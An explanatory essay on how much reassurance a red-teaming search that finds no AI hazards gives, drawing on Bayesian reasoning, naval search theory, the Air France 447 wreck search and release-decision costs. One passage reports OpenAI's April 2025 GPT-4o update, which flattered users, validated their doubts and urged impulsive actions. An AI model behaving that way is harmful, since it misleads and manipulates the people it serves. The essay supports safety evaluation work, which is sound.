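# Valuing null results from open-ended searches for AI risks

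## What it means to search for unknown AI risks and find none

In an open-ended search for AI risks, testers examine an AI system for hazards without deciding in advance which kinds to look for. A hazard here is a property or behaviour of the system that could lead to serious harm. The testers use the system in many ways, watch what it does and write down anything that looks dangerous. If they finish and report no new hazard, the outcome is a null result.

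A null result may mean that the system has no serious hazards or that the testers looked in the wrong places, and the testers would report the same thing either way. Anyone who relies on the search, whether the developer who paid for it, a regulator or a member of the public, has to judge how much reassurance it gives.

### Tests for named hazards and open-ended searches

Most safety testing targets a risk chosen in advance. For example, before OpenAI releases a frontier model, it checks whether the model could cause severe harm through cyberattacks or the creation of bioweapons, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The developer decides which ability would be dangerous and sets tasks that measure it. Many developers also set a level of performance that triggers extra safeguards, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and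 colleagues, 2026) calls a capability threshold. If the model stays below the threshold, the result has a narrow but clear meaning: the model did not show this ability on these tasks under these conditions.

An open-ended search can find problems that tests for named hazards do not cover. When testers tried the speech feature of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, they found cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of discovering a new risk. Once someone describes such a behaviour, developers can write a test for it, so open-ended searches supply many of the named hazards that developers later test for.

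This work is usually called red teaming. The US military used the term in the 1960s for exercises in which one team played the Soviet Union, and AI developers now apply it to almost any structured attempt to provoke bad behaviour from a model. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testers who explore for new risks often receive open-ended instructions and the freedom to try what they like, while more structured campaigns specify the domains and threat models (descriptions of who might do what harm, and to whom). Many campaigns fall in between, with the developer naming a broad field such as cybersecurity and the testers deciding what to look for within it.

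Developers run searches with their own staff and with outside subject experts, academic groups, specialist firms, and members of the public who compete for prizes. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, also use red teaming. Testers may write every prompt by hand, or have another AI model generate prompts and a classifier (a program that sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable) grade the answers. They may also combine the two by writing a first set of prompts and using software to generate many more from it.

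European rules have made some of this testing part of compliance. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), to help developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) follow the EU's AI Act. The code treats evaluations as integral throughout a model's life, and Ziosi and colleagues note that it calls for independent outside assessors under certain conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test against "a range of foreseeable harms". It is harder to write guidance for harms that nobody foresees. Ziosi and colleagues say that existing techniques for identifying risk capture unknown risks poorly, and they relay a warning that a long published list of AI risks can give a false impression of completeness.

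### Four situations behind "nothing found"

In the best case, a search finds no hazard because there was none to find. A search can support this explanation only indirectly, by making the others less likely.

The testers may also have missed a hazard. Some harmful behaviour appears only under particular conditions, which the testers may never create. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators often give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the results. They also cite studies suggesting that audits miss some risks when auditors see only a model's outputs, and add that auditors may need its training data or internal workings to interpret its behaviour reliably. A tester who works on an early snapshot, before the developer has added safeguards, is also examining a different system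 from the one the public will use.

Sometimes testers see a hazard and do not recognise it as one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Before the launch, OpenAI's own experts talked to the model in sessions that the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

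Staff at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no step in the process linked the testers' unease to that known risk, and the decision-makers let favourable user ratings outweigh the unease. Automated searches can fail in a similar way. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, observe that when language models do the red teaming, the classifiers that grade the answers have been trained on existing datasets, which cover only certain types of offensive reply. Such a classifier could miss a new kind of harmful answer, and the search would then record nothing.

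Lastly, the search may have been too thin to show whether a risk exists. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found that crowdsourced testers working under time limits tended to stay in areas where they could easily get the model to misbehave. Areas that take more effort to attack "may remain completely untested". Making many attempts doesn't prevent this. One of the six exercises, run by Anthropic, another AI developer, produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks, yet some of its testers kept returning to the same area of risk. A thin search differs from a miss because a search can be too thin even when there is no hazard to find.

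### Putting the four situations into probabilities

Suppose a family thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that mice live in their attic. This is their prior, the probability they give to a hypothesis before they know the result of a search. They hire an inspector. If there are mice, he finds signs of them 80 per cent of the time, which is his detection probability. If there are no mice, he mistakes old dirt for droppings 5 per cent of the time, which is his false alarm rate.

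The inspector reports that he found nothing. Imagine 1,000 families in the same position. Mice live in 300 of the attics, and the inspector finds nothing in 60 of those. The other 700 attics have no mice, and he finds nothing in 665 of them. So 725 families are told that nothing was found, and 60 of them, about 8 per cent, have mice. The family's posterior probability of having mice, meaning the probability after the result is known, is therefore about 8 per cent.

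The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the inspector finds nothing in 20 per cent of attics with mice and in 95 per cent of attics without, so the ratio is about 0.21. A ratio of 1 would leave the family's estimate unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the estimate should drop.

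If the inspector only puts his head through the hatch for ten seconds, his detection probability falls to 10 per cent and his false alarm rate stays at 5. The likelihood ratio of "nothing found" is then about 0.95, and the family's estimate moves from 30 per cent to 29. The report from this thin search has the same wording as before but is weaker evidence, so the words "nothing found" have no fixed value.

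The detection rate and the false alarm rate are both hard to estimate for AI systems. A team testing for a named hazard can at least say what would count as detecting it, but in an open-ended search the detection rate is an average over hazards that nobody has listed. Auditors can estimate it roughly by planting known faults in a model and seeing whether searchers find them. The false alarm rate depends on what the testers count as a find. For example, OpenAI wrote its account of the sycophancy episode afterwards, when it knew which remarks had mattered. The expert testers' remark that the model felt slightly off was a weak warning if they also say this before many harmless updates, and a strong one if they rarely do. OpenAI gives no figure for this, so an outsider cannot tell how bad the decision was given the information available at the time.

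### Absence of evidence

People often answer a null result by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Carl Sagan and Ann Druyan put the saying in a list of fallacies in 1995, but Matthew Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces its earliest known appearance to an 1895 paper by the geologist Thomas Sheppard. Sheppard was arguing with Henry Howorth, who thought that Danish pirates, not glaciers, had brought certain foreign rocks to England, as anchors for their ships. Howorth asked why there was no ridge of debris, which glaciers leave at their front edge. Sheppard replied that a missing ridge would not prove that there had been no ice, and he credited the saying to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

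Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists held that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the rocks. Bell answered that such a sea would have left traces all over the country, that those traces were missing, and that later glaciers could not plausibly have removed them all. He concluded that the land had not been under water. The two arguments differ in how much evidence one should expect to find if the hypothesis were true.

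The philosopher Elliott Sober made this a general argument in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a search has detection probability *d* and false alarm rate *f*. A find is evidence for a hazard if *d* is greater than *f*. The probability of finding nothing is 1 − *d* if there is a hazard and 1 − *f* if there is none. If *d* is greater than *f*, 1 − *d* is smaller than 1 − *f*, so finding nothing is evidence against the hazard. Anyone who would have treated a find as evidence must therefore treat the null result as evidence too.

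The saying is therefore false as a general rule. It is true in the special case where *d* equals *f*, which includes the case where nobody searched, since "nothing found" is then certain whether or not a hazard exists. A developer who says there is no evidence of a danger without having looked for it has given no reason to think the danger is absent.

Sober's argument also explains why the saying seems right so often. His main example is how finding an intermediate fossil, or failing to find one, bears on the claim that two species share an ancestor. Fossils are rare, so suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of finding an intermediate is 1 per cent if the species share an ancestor and 0.01 per cent if they do not. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of 100, which is strong evidence of a shared ancestor. Finding none has a ratio of about 0.99, which is evidence of absence, but very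 weak. When the difference is this small, Sober writes, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference". Palaeontologists believed that the coelacanth, a fish, had been extinct since the Cretaceous because later rocks held no fossils of it, but one was found alive near South Africa in 1938.

Brewer thinks this view is incomplete. Some geologists argue that plate tectonics in its present form began less than a billion years ago, because most older layers lack certain rocks that form when plates collide. Evidence that old is unlikely to survive, so on Sober's account its absence should count for almost nothing. Yet Brewer defends treating the missing rocks as evidence that this form of plate tectonics had not yet begun, because doing so pushes geologists to examine their background assumptions, such as whether erosion destroys all these rocks at the same rate.

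This is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not make the hypothesis any less probable. In Brewer's own example, the geologist Robert Stern takes care to argue that the rocks would have survived. The distinction matters in practice for AI because a developer who provisionally accepts a weak null result may release a dangerous model, whereas a geologist who does so risks some wasted research. Brewer's advice is still useful for following up a search. A team that found nothing can write down what must be true for the result to be reassuring, for example that the behaviour would have appeared in the model's outputs and that somebody would have recognised it, and then check those assumptions.

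### What the sponsors of a search have to settle

The people who commissioned the search must first decide how much to lower their estimate of the danger. Sober's argument implies that the estimate should fall, but the size of the drop depends on how likely the search was to detect a danger if one existed, which they usually do not know.

Those who run a search also have to decide what to report. Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedure for disclosing the results of red teaming, and organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases studied. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still saw little consensus on how assessors should disclose the findings of outside assessments. The lack of a standard matters more for null results, because readers can judge a reported hazard from an example but can judge a null result only from the description of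 the search.

If sponsors pay testers for each harmful output, testers have a reason to keep searching where such outputs are easy to find. But sponsors who welcome a report of no findings without asking how the testers worked are rewarding them for not looking very hard. That danger is greatest where the developer chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement Ziosi and colleagues describe as common in early audits that were called "external".

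## Updating and deciding when the possible hazards can be listed

Sponsors can calculate how far a null result should lower their estimate of the danger if they can list the areas where a hazard might lie and have some idea how well the testers searched each one. The method comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost or hidden things. According to Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986), the theory began in the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and his colleagues were helping the US Navy hunt submarines. Analysts later used it to look for a hydrogen bomb in the sea near Palomares in Spain in 1966, the nuclear submarine *Scorpion* in 1968 and unexploded ordnance in the Suez Canal in 1974.

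The calculation for finding a lost submarine assumes there is exactly one, so it needs small changes to work for an AI model, which may have no hazards or several. It also leaves out any hazard outside the listed areas, which is a harder problem that needs other methods.

### The posterior after a failed search

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a serious hazard. Nobody can say exactly what the hazard would be, but the staff can divide the possibilities into three areas. Area A is help with crimes such as fraud and hacking, area B is harm to users in ordinary conversation, and area C is dangerous behaviour that appears only when the model works alone for days. The staff put 6 of the 10 percentage points on A, 3 on B and 1 on C. (All the figures in this example are hypothetical.)

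Testers then search all three areas. If there is a hazard in A, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. The chance is 80 per cent in B but only 20 per cent in C, because trials in C last for days and are expensive. The testers never raise a false alarm. They finish the search and report that they found no hazards.

Of 10,000 models in this position, 600 would have a hazard in area A, and the testers would miss it in 60 of them. They would also miss 60 of the 300 hazards in B and 80 of the 100 in C. In total, 200 models would have a hazard that the testers missed, and 9,000 would have no hazard. The developer knows only that its model is one of these 9,200, so the probability of a hazard is now 200 in 9,200, or 2.17 per cent.

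| Area | Prior | Detection probability | Hazards missed per 10,000 models | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 0.9 | 60 | 0.65% |
| B | 3% | 0.8 | 60 | 0.65% |
| C | 1% | 0.2 | 80 | 0.87% |
| All | 10% | 0.8 | 200 | 2.17% |

The same steps give a general formula. Write *p*ᵢ for the prior probability that the hazard lies in area *i*, and *d*ᵢ for the probability that the testers find it if it is there. The probability that there is a hazard in area *i* and the testers miss it is *p*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ). With no false alarms, the testers report nothing unless they find a real hazard, so the probability of a null result is 1 minus the sum of *p*ⱼ*d*ⱼ over all the areas. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior for area *i* is

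*p*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ) / (1 − Σ*p*ⱼ*d*ⱼ).

Adding the posteriors for each area gives the posterior probability that any hazard exists, which is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Here *p* is the total prior and *d* is the overall detection probability, the average of the *d*ᵢ weighted by each area's prior. In the example, *d* is 0.8.

Area C was the least likely place for a hazard before the search and is now the most likely, even though its own probability fell slightly, from 1 per cent to 0.87. An area's probability rises only if the testers' chance of finding a hazard there, if one existed, was lower than the chance that the whole search would find something (8 per cent). If nobody had looked at C, its probability would have risen to 1.08 per cent. A failed search shifts probability towards less thoroughly searched areas far more when the target is a wreck, because a wreck has to be somewhere. If the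 three areas had held a sunken ship with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the same failed search would have raised C from 10 per cent to 40.

The formula assumes there is at most one hazard. If each area could hold a hazard independently of the others, the developer would update each area's probability separately, and the chance of at least one hazard after the null result would be 2.04 per cent. The two methods give nearly the same result when the probabilities are low.

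### From effort to detection probability

The detection probabilities in the example came from nowhere. Search theory derives them from the amount of effort, and the most widely used rule is Koopman's formula for random search. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, sets out the argument. An object is equally likely to be anywhere in a region of size *R*. A searcher follows a path of length *L* and sees everything within a strip of width *W* along it. Cut the path into *n* equal pieces. Each piece covers an area of *WL*/*n*, so its chance of passing over the object is *WL*/(*nR*). If the pieces fall independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − *WL*/(*nR*)) multiplied by itself *n* times. As *n* grows this approaches e^(−*WL*/*R*). Writing *z* for the effort *WL*/*R*, the detection probability is

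1 − e^(−*z*).

One unit of effort covers the region once if no ground is searched twice. A random searcher covers some ground more than once, and so finds the object only 63 per cent of the time with one unit, 86 per cent with two and 95 per cent with three. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, compares this with a searcher who moves in perfect parallel strips and is certain to succeed after one unit. Real searches generally fall between the two. Braga prefers the random formula for planning because small navigation errors open gaps between the strips. In his example, an aircraft that sweeps a strip 40 miles wide and strays by about 20 miles does no better than a random searcher.

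The testers in the example put 2.3 of these units of effort into area A, 1.6 into B and 0.22 into C. Raising the detection probability in C from 0.2 to 0.9 would take about ten times the effort they have already put in there. If they did this and again found nothing, the total posterior would fall from 2.17 to 1.42 per cent.

Shubert thinks the weak assumption in Koopman's argument is that the pieces of a searcher's path are independent. A ship cannot jump to an unrelated place from one moment to the next, so neighbouring pieces of its path must be close together. He instead modelled the path as continuous random motion along a line. Early in such a search, doubling the time multiplies the detection probability by about 1.4, whereas under Koopman's formula the probability doubles. The average time to find the object grows with the square of the region's length, rather than in proportion to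 the length as in Koopman's formula. Braga calls Koopman's formula a lower bound on what a search achieves, but a searcher who keeps drifting back over the same ground can do worse. The crowdsourced testers that Feffer and colleagues described searched in this way, because they stayed where the model was easy to provoke.

The formula also implies that enough effort will find any hazard. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, judged Koopman's assumption fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others. One is that a sensor may be unable to detect certain objects at all. Suppose the developer repeats the whole search and again finds nothing. If any misses in the first search were bad luck, and each hazard has the same chance of detection the second time, the posterior falls from 2.17 per cent to 0.90. If the testers missed hazards because their grading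 software cannot recognise them, the second search will miss them too, and the posterior stays at 2.17. A sponsor who treats repeated runs of one method as independent will therefore be too confident.

Where to look next also depends on why the detection probability is low. In an example from Braga, a target has an 80 per cent chance of being in one cell and a 20 per cent chance of being in another, and each look in the right cell finds it 60 per cent of the time. After one failed look in the likelier cell, the chance that the target is there is still about 62 per cent, so the searcher should look there again. Richardson notes that optimal plans often search likely areas repeatedly in this way.

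In the developer's case, where to search next depends on why area C scored badly. If C was hard to search and the testers spent as long on it as on A, the same amount of work again has a 0.17 per cent chance of finding something in C and a 0.59 per cent chance in A. They should go back to A, even though a hazard is now more likely to be in C. If C scored badly only because they spent a tenth of the time there, they should search C next. This assumes that any misses in A were bad luck and that a second search could succeed.

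When testers quote a single detection figure, they usually mean the chance of detecting a hazard that lies in the areas they searched. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* distinguishes the probability that the search area contains the object from the probability of detecting the object if it does. In one of its examples these are 65 per cent and 79 per cent, and their product, 51 per cent, is the search's chance of success. If an assessor reports only the 79 per cent, the sponsor cannot calculate the chance of success without also knowing how likely a hazard was to lie in the areas searched.

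### When a null result changes a decision

The posterior matters only through the developer's decision about whether to release the model. Suppose that releasing a model with a hazard causes a loss of 100, in whatever units the developer uses for harm and money together. A precaution, such as limiting the release to a few vetted customers, prevents the harm but causes a loss of 5 whether or not there is a hazard. Releasing without the precaution is the better choice when the probability of a hazard is below 5 per cent, because the expected loss is then less than 5.

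Without the search, the developer faces an expected cost of 10 if it releases and 5 if it takes the precaution, so it takes the precaution. If the testers find a hazard, the developer also takes the precaution. If they find nothing, the probability of a hazard drops to 2.17 per cent and the developer releases, at an expected cost of 2.17.

The search is worth the amount by which it lowers the developer's expected cost. The testers find nothing with probability 0.92, and in that case the developer saves 5 − 2.17 = 2.83. If they find something, the developer saves nothing, because it would have taken the precaution anyway. The whole value of the search therefore comes from the null result and equals 0.92 × 2.83 ≈ 2.6, which is the most the developer should pay for it.

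This depends on the search having an overall detection probability *d* above about 0.53, the value at which the posterior equals 5 per cent. If the search is weaker than that, the developer takes the precaution whether or not the search finds anything, so the search is worth nothing to it. Above 0.53, the search's value is 9.5*d* − 5, which rises to 4.5 for a perfect search.

If the prior is 3 per cent, the developer would release without any search, at an expected loss of 3. A null result lowers the probability further, so the developer would still release. With the same overall detection probability of 0.8, the testers find a hazard 2.4 per cent of the time, and each find replaces a loss of 100 from the harm with a loss of 5 from the precaution. The search is therefore worth 0.024 × 95 = 2.28, all of it from the chance of a find. Even a weak search has some value here because any real find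 changes the decision.

| | Prior 10% | Prior 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Choice without a search | Take the precaution | Release |
| Choice after a null result | Release | Release |
| Choice after a find | Take the precaution | Take the precaution |
| Value from null results | 2.6 | 0 |
| Value from finds | 0 | 2.28 |

With these costs, the value of this search peaks at 3.8 when the prior is 5 per cent, where the developer has no reason to prefer either option. It falls to zero when the prior reaches about 21 per cent, because even a null result then leaves the risk too high for release.

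The size of the possible harm matters as much as the quality of the search. If a hazard would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the developer should release the model only when the hazard's probability is below 0.5 per cent. With a prior of 10 per cent, a null result could bring the probability that low only if the overall detection probability were above 0.95. A search that justifies releasing a model with moderate risks may therefore be useless for deciding whether to release one with catastrophic risks.

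False alarms reduce the value of the search slightly. If the testers wrongly report a hazard in 5 per cent of the models that have none, the value falls from 2.6 to 2.4 because the developer sometimes takes a precaution it did not need. Chung and Silvestrini (2014) study a searcher whose detector can both miss a target and report one that is absent, in *Modeling and analysis of exhaustive probabilistic search*. The searcher updates the probability that a target is present after each observation and stops when that probability crosses an upper or a lower threshold.

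A developer should keep searching for as long as further searching is likely to save more than it costs, rather than stop as soon as it reaches a lower threshold of 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the expected cost of releasing equals the cost of the precaution, so a developer that stops there has paid for a search and gained almost nothing.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France airliner flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disappeared over the Atlantic in stormy weather with 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck. In July 2010 the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, asked a team of search theorists to work out where it was most likely to be, given everything known about the flight and where people had already looked. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's work.

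The aircraft had automatically transmitted its position shortly before it vanished, and the BEA calculated that it could not have flown more than 40 nautical miles from there. Four searches had failed by the time the team started work:

- For almost six days, aircraft and ships looked for debris on the surface and saw none.
- For 31 days in June and July 2009, two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders.
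- In August 2009, a research vessel used sonar to scan an area of seabed further south, where the ships had not listened.
- In April and May 2010, sonar teams searched a rectangle to the north and west that oceanographers had given a 95 per cent chance of holding the wreck, and then went beyond it.

The team's prior combined three parts. The team spread 35 per cent of the probability evenly over the circle. It based another 35 per cent on nine earlier accidents in which an aircraft went out of control at cruising height, all of which ended within 20 nautical miles. The last 30 per cent came from tracing the drift of recovered bodies backwards, and the team gave this part the lowest weight because the currents were so uncertain.

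The analysts then drew 75,000 possible wreck positions from this prior. For each position, they estimated the probability that a given search would have found a wreck there and multiplied the position's weight by the probability of a miss. They then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. They repeated this for each search in turn, using the posterior from one as the prior for the next. The formula is the same as in the developer's example, except that it covers 75,000 positions instead of three areas and assumes there is a wreck to find.

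The team spent much of its effort deciding how much each failed search should count. The surface search found no debris for six days. The team thought this so unlikely for a search working as planned that it assigned a 70 per cent probability to the search having been ineffective for most of that time, for unknown reasons. So even a position that the search aircraft had apparently covered perfectly kept at least 70 per cent of its weight. The team assumed a detection probability of 0.9 for the sonar searches, partly because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed.

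The listening search was harder to judge. The team capped the chance of hearing a working beacon at 90 per cent, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches. Earlier crashes suggested that a single beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving. The ships therefore had a 92 per cent chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons if the beacons survived or failed independently, but only a 72 per cent chance if they survived or failed together. The team gave the second case three quarters of the weight, which put the overall chance at 77 per cent. Every position within 1,730 metres of the ships' tracks therefore kept 23 per cent of its weight.

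The BEA published the study in January 2011 and used its map to plan the next search, which began at the centre of the distribution. After one week, on 3 April, the searchers found the wreck about 14,000 feet down.

The wreck lay in an area where the ships had listened thoroughly for the beacons. The BEA later recovered one recorder with its beacon still attached and connected the beacon to a fully charged battery, but it made no sound. Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons probably failed in the crash. If so, the ships could not have heard them anywhere, and hearing nothing was no evidence about where the wreck was. By assuming a 0.77 chance that the search would detect a wreck in the area it covered, the team had cut the odds of the right area, relative to places where nobody had listened, to less than a quarter of what they should have been.

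The team already doubted the beacons, so it drew a second map assuming that both had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. The team wrote that, in hindsight, it should have jointly calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of each location.

Allowing for broken beacons still mattered, because it left some probability that the wreck was in the area where the ships had listened. In a simplified example, the wreck is equally likely to be inside or outside that area. After the silence, the probability that it is inside falls from 50 per cent to about 19. If a sonar search with a detection probability of 0.9 then covers everything outside and also fails, the probability rises to about 70 per cent. Had the team treated the silence as proof that the wreck was elsewhere, the area would have had a probability of zero, and no number of failed searches elsewhere could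 have raised it.

Stone and colleagues say that planning the 2010 search without a Bayesian approach delayed the discovery by up to a year. They are judging their own method from one success, so this is weak evidence that it works better in general. INFORMS's *Search Theory* (2017), a profile of Lawrence Stone published by a professional society for operations research, describes a broader comparison. In the US Navy's hunt for Soviet submarines, some missions used a Bayesian planning program and others used the older manual method. Stone recalls that crews using the program were about twice as likely to detect a submarine, but the profile gives no underlying figures.

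### When the prior is wrong

The prior for Air France 447 and the weights on its three sources rested partly on judgement. According to INFORMS, Koopman objected to such subjective probabilities, and he and Stone disagreed a good deal about Stone's 1975 textbook. Stone answered that search theory is hard to apply without subjective probabilities, because nobody can crash the same aircraft a thousand times and count where it lands. Developers have the same difficulty with a new model, because they have no long record of similar models from which to count hazards. Even if they refuse to state a prior, they still have to decide whether to release the model, and that decision will imply one.

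Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, shows how a mistaken prior can mislead a searcher. The subjective detection probability, which the searcher can calculate, averages the chance of detection over all the places where the object might be, weighted by the searcher's prior. The searcher cannot know the true detection probability, because it depends only on how much effort went to the place where the object is.

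In one of Hong's examples, an object is in one of two places, and the searcher gives the first a probability of two thirds. Koopman's formula describes detection in both places, and the searcher has two units of effort to divide between them. The plan with the highest subjective probability of success puts 1.35 units into the first place and 0.65 into the second, which gives the searcher a 65 per cent expectation of success. If the object is in the first place, the plan's actual chance of success is 74 per cent, and a plan that put even more effort there would have reached 82 per cent. If the object is in the second place, the actual chance is only 48 per cent, so a searcher who finds nothing and calculates as though it were 65 per cent claims too much for the null result.

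Hong also shows that no plan can guarantee the highest true detection probability, because the searcher would have to know the right spot and put all the effort there.

The same mistake can reverse the developer's decision. Suppose the staff were right that there was a 10 per cent chance of a hazard but ranked the areas in reverse order, and the correct figures were 1 per cent for A, 3 for B and 6 for C. The testers did the same work and found nothing. The overall detection probability is now 0.45, because most of the risk lies where they were least likely to detect a hazard. The posterior is 5.8 per cent, and the developer should take the precaution. Disagreement about which areas are dangerous can therefore matter more than disagreement about the model's overall risk.

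A long search can make up for a poor prior. Hong proves that the true detection probability of the optimal plan approaches 1 as effort grows without bound, provided that the prior gave the right place some probability and that enough effort there would eventually reveal the object. If the prior gave that place no probability, the plan never includes a search there. The second condition fails when the sensor cannot detect the object, as happened with the dead beacons.

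When experts disagree about where to look, planners usually blend their opinions into one prior and plan from that. Hong points out that they could instead make a separate plan for each expert and divide the effort between the plans. In his two-place example, this gives a higher true detection probability, but the object is in the place that the more trusted and more confident expert favoured. If it were in the other place, the blended prior would have done better. The example shows that blending is not always best, but it gives a red-teaming sponsor no general reason to prefer separate plans.

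### How a null result loses force with time

Most of the searches above were for stationary objects. In the early 1970s Richardson persuaded the US Coast Guard to commission a program for planning searches for people and boats adrift at sea. As INFORMS describes it, the program first lowered the probability of the places where a search had failed. It then shifted every possible position to account for the estimated winds and currents before the next search. A patch of sea that was empty in the morning may hold the life raft by the afternoon, so some probability returns to areas already searched.

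AI models also change after testing, as developers retrain them, revise their instructions and connect them to new tools. Each change can create a hazard that did not exist during testing. If the probability of a hazard is *p* and a change has a probability *h* of creating a new one, the probability afterwards is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*). The developer in the example released its model when the probability of a hazard was 2.17 per cent. If each later update has a 1 per cent chance of adding a hazard, the probability rises to 3.15 per cent after one update, 4.12 after two and 5.08 after three. The third update puts it above the 5 per cent limit, so the null result no longer justifies the release, even though nobody has reported a problem.

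An update might also remove a hazard, but it would be unwise to count on this. Testers who found nothing can't tell the developer what specifically to repair, so any removal would be by luck.

A change can also make old tests irrelevant without creating a new kind of hazard. Suppose the developer gives the model internet access, and the tests in area A covered only what it could do without that access. The detection probability of 0.9 no longer applies to A. If the old tests now provide no evidence about A, it returns to its full prior weight, while the results for B and C still hold. The total posterior rises to 7.6 per cent, and the developer should restore the precaution until somebody retests A. The original prior may also be too low, since a model with internet access can do more harm.

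The same caution applies to detection probabilities borrowed from another system. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's guide, a searcher's effective sweep width depends on the observer, the object and the conditions. Tired crews see less, and a small object in rough water is harder to spot than a large one in calm water.

Even so, sea rescue planners relied for about fifty years on a detection model that Koopman had devised for patrol aircraft looking for the wakes of warships. According to the guide, the model's assumptions do not hold in the vast majority of rescues, and its main advantage is that it gives a physical account, however crude, of how people spot things at sea. The Coast Guard later ran experiments to get better estimates. A developer that reuses the detection rate from last year's AI model takes a similar shortcut, and should check the rate on the new model, for example by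 planting known faults in it.

Testers do not have to repeat the whole search after every change if they know which results the change affected. In the internet example, the results from areas B and C still apply. If testers search area A again with internet access on, using tests with a 90 per cent chance of finding any hazard there, and they find nothing, the estimate returns to 2.17 per cent.

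## Updating on hazards that nobody has listed

The developer's figure of 2.17 per cent covers only the three areas its staff listed, so it assigns zero probability to any other kind of hazard. Philosophers of science call the missing entry the catch-all hypothesis. For an AI model, this is the hypothesis that the model poses a kind of hazard nobody has listed.

Suppose the staff add the catch-all and give it 3 percentage points, on top of the 10 they gave to the listed areas. To update on the null result, they also need to estimate the chance that the testers would have found an unlisted hazard. If that chance is 80 per cent, the same as for the listed areas together, the probability that the model has a hazard falls to 2.9 per cent. If the chance is zero, the probability falls only to 5.4 per cent. The developer's limit for release is 5 per cent, which lies between these two results, so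 the release decision depends on a number that the staff have no obvious way to estimate.

### Why the catch-all has no definite likelihood

The staff can estimate how often the testers would miss a hazard in area A, because they know what help with fraud looks like and how the testers looked for it. But to work out the average chance of missing "some other kind of hazard", they would need a list of the hazards they have failed to think of. The philosophers Abner Shimony (1970) and John Earman (1992) both saw this problem as an obstacle to applying Bayes' rule to scientific theories.

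The statistician G. A. Barnard put a related objection to Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted as Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and Barnard did not believe anyone could ever list every hypothesis that might explain some data. This objection does not affect comparisons between listed hypotheses. After the developer's null result, hazards in areas A and B are equally likely, whatever else may be wrong with the model. But the developer also needs the probability that the model has no hazard at all, and that probability depends on the catch-all.

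The catch-all can matter after a null result even if its prior is small. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) examines the assumption behind leaving it out, which is that anyone who can approximate the prior probability of all the alternatives to a theory can also approximate how well those alternatives predict the evidence. The developer's case shows how the assumption can fail. If the catch-all has a prior of only 1 per cent, it makes up one eleventh of the total risk before the search. If the testers could not have found such a hazard, it makes up a third of the risk after a null result, because the search has removed most of the other risk.

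Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, accept the vagueness and describe the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. For the developer, this would give a range of 2.9 to 5.4 per cent. Always using the top of the range, as a cautious developer might, would mean assuming that testers can never find an unlisted hazard. They sometimes do, as when testers of GPT-4o heard the model imitate a user's voice.

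### Unconceived alternatives and growing awareness

The history of science gives some reason not to set the catch-all's prior too low. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of the time equally well and that later scientists accepted. Some of his main cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity, in which Darwin and others each defended a theory without thinking of the alternatives that eventually replaced it. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Anjan Chakravartty, also a philosopher, called this argument a red herring, but Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, replies that the problem of unconceived alternatives shows something deep about science.

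Stanford's cases show that capable people can overlook the right answer for decades. But he chose cases in which an overlooked theory later won, so they don't provide a rate that a developer could use as a prior. Fundamental theories of heredity are also a poor match for the faults of a particular AI model. A developer would learn more from its own past releases, by counting the serious problems discovered after release and checking how many fitted a category its staff had listed beforehand.

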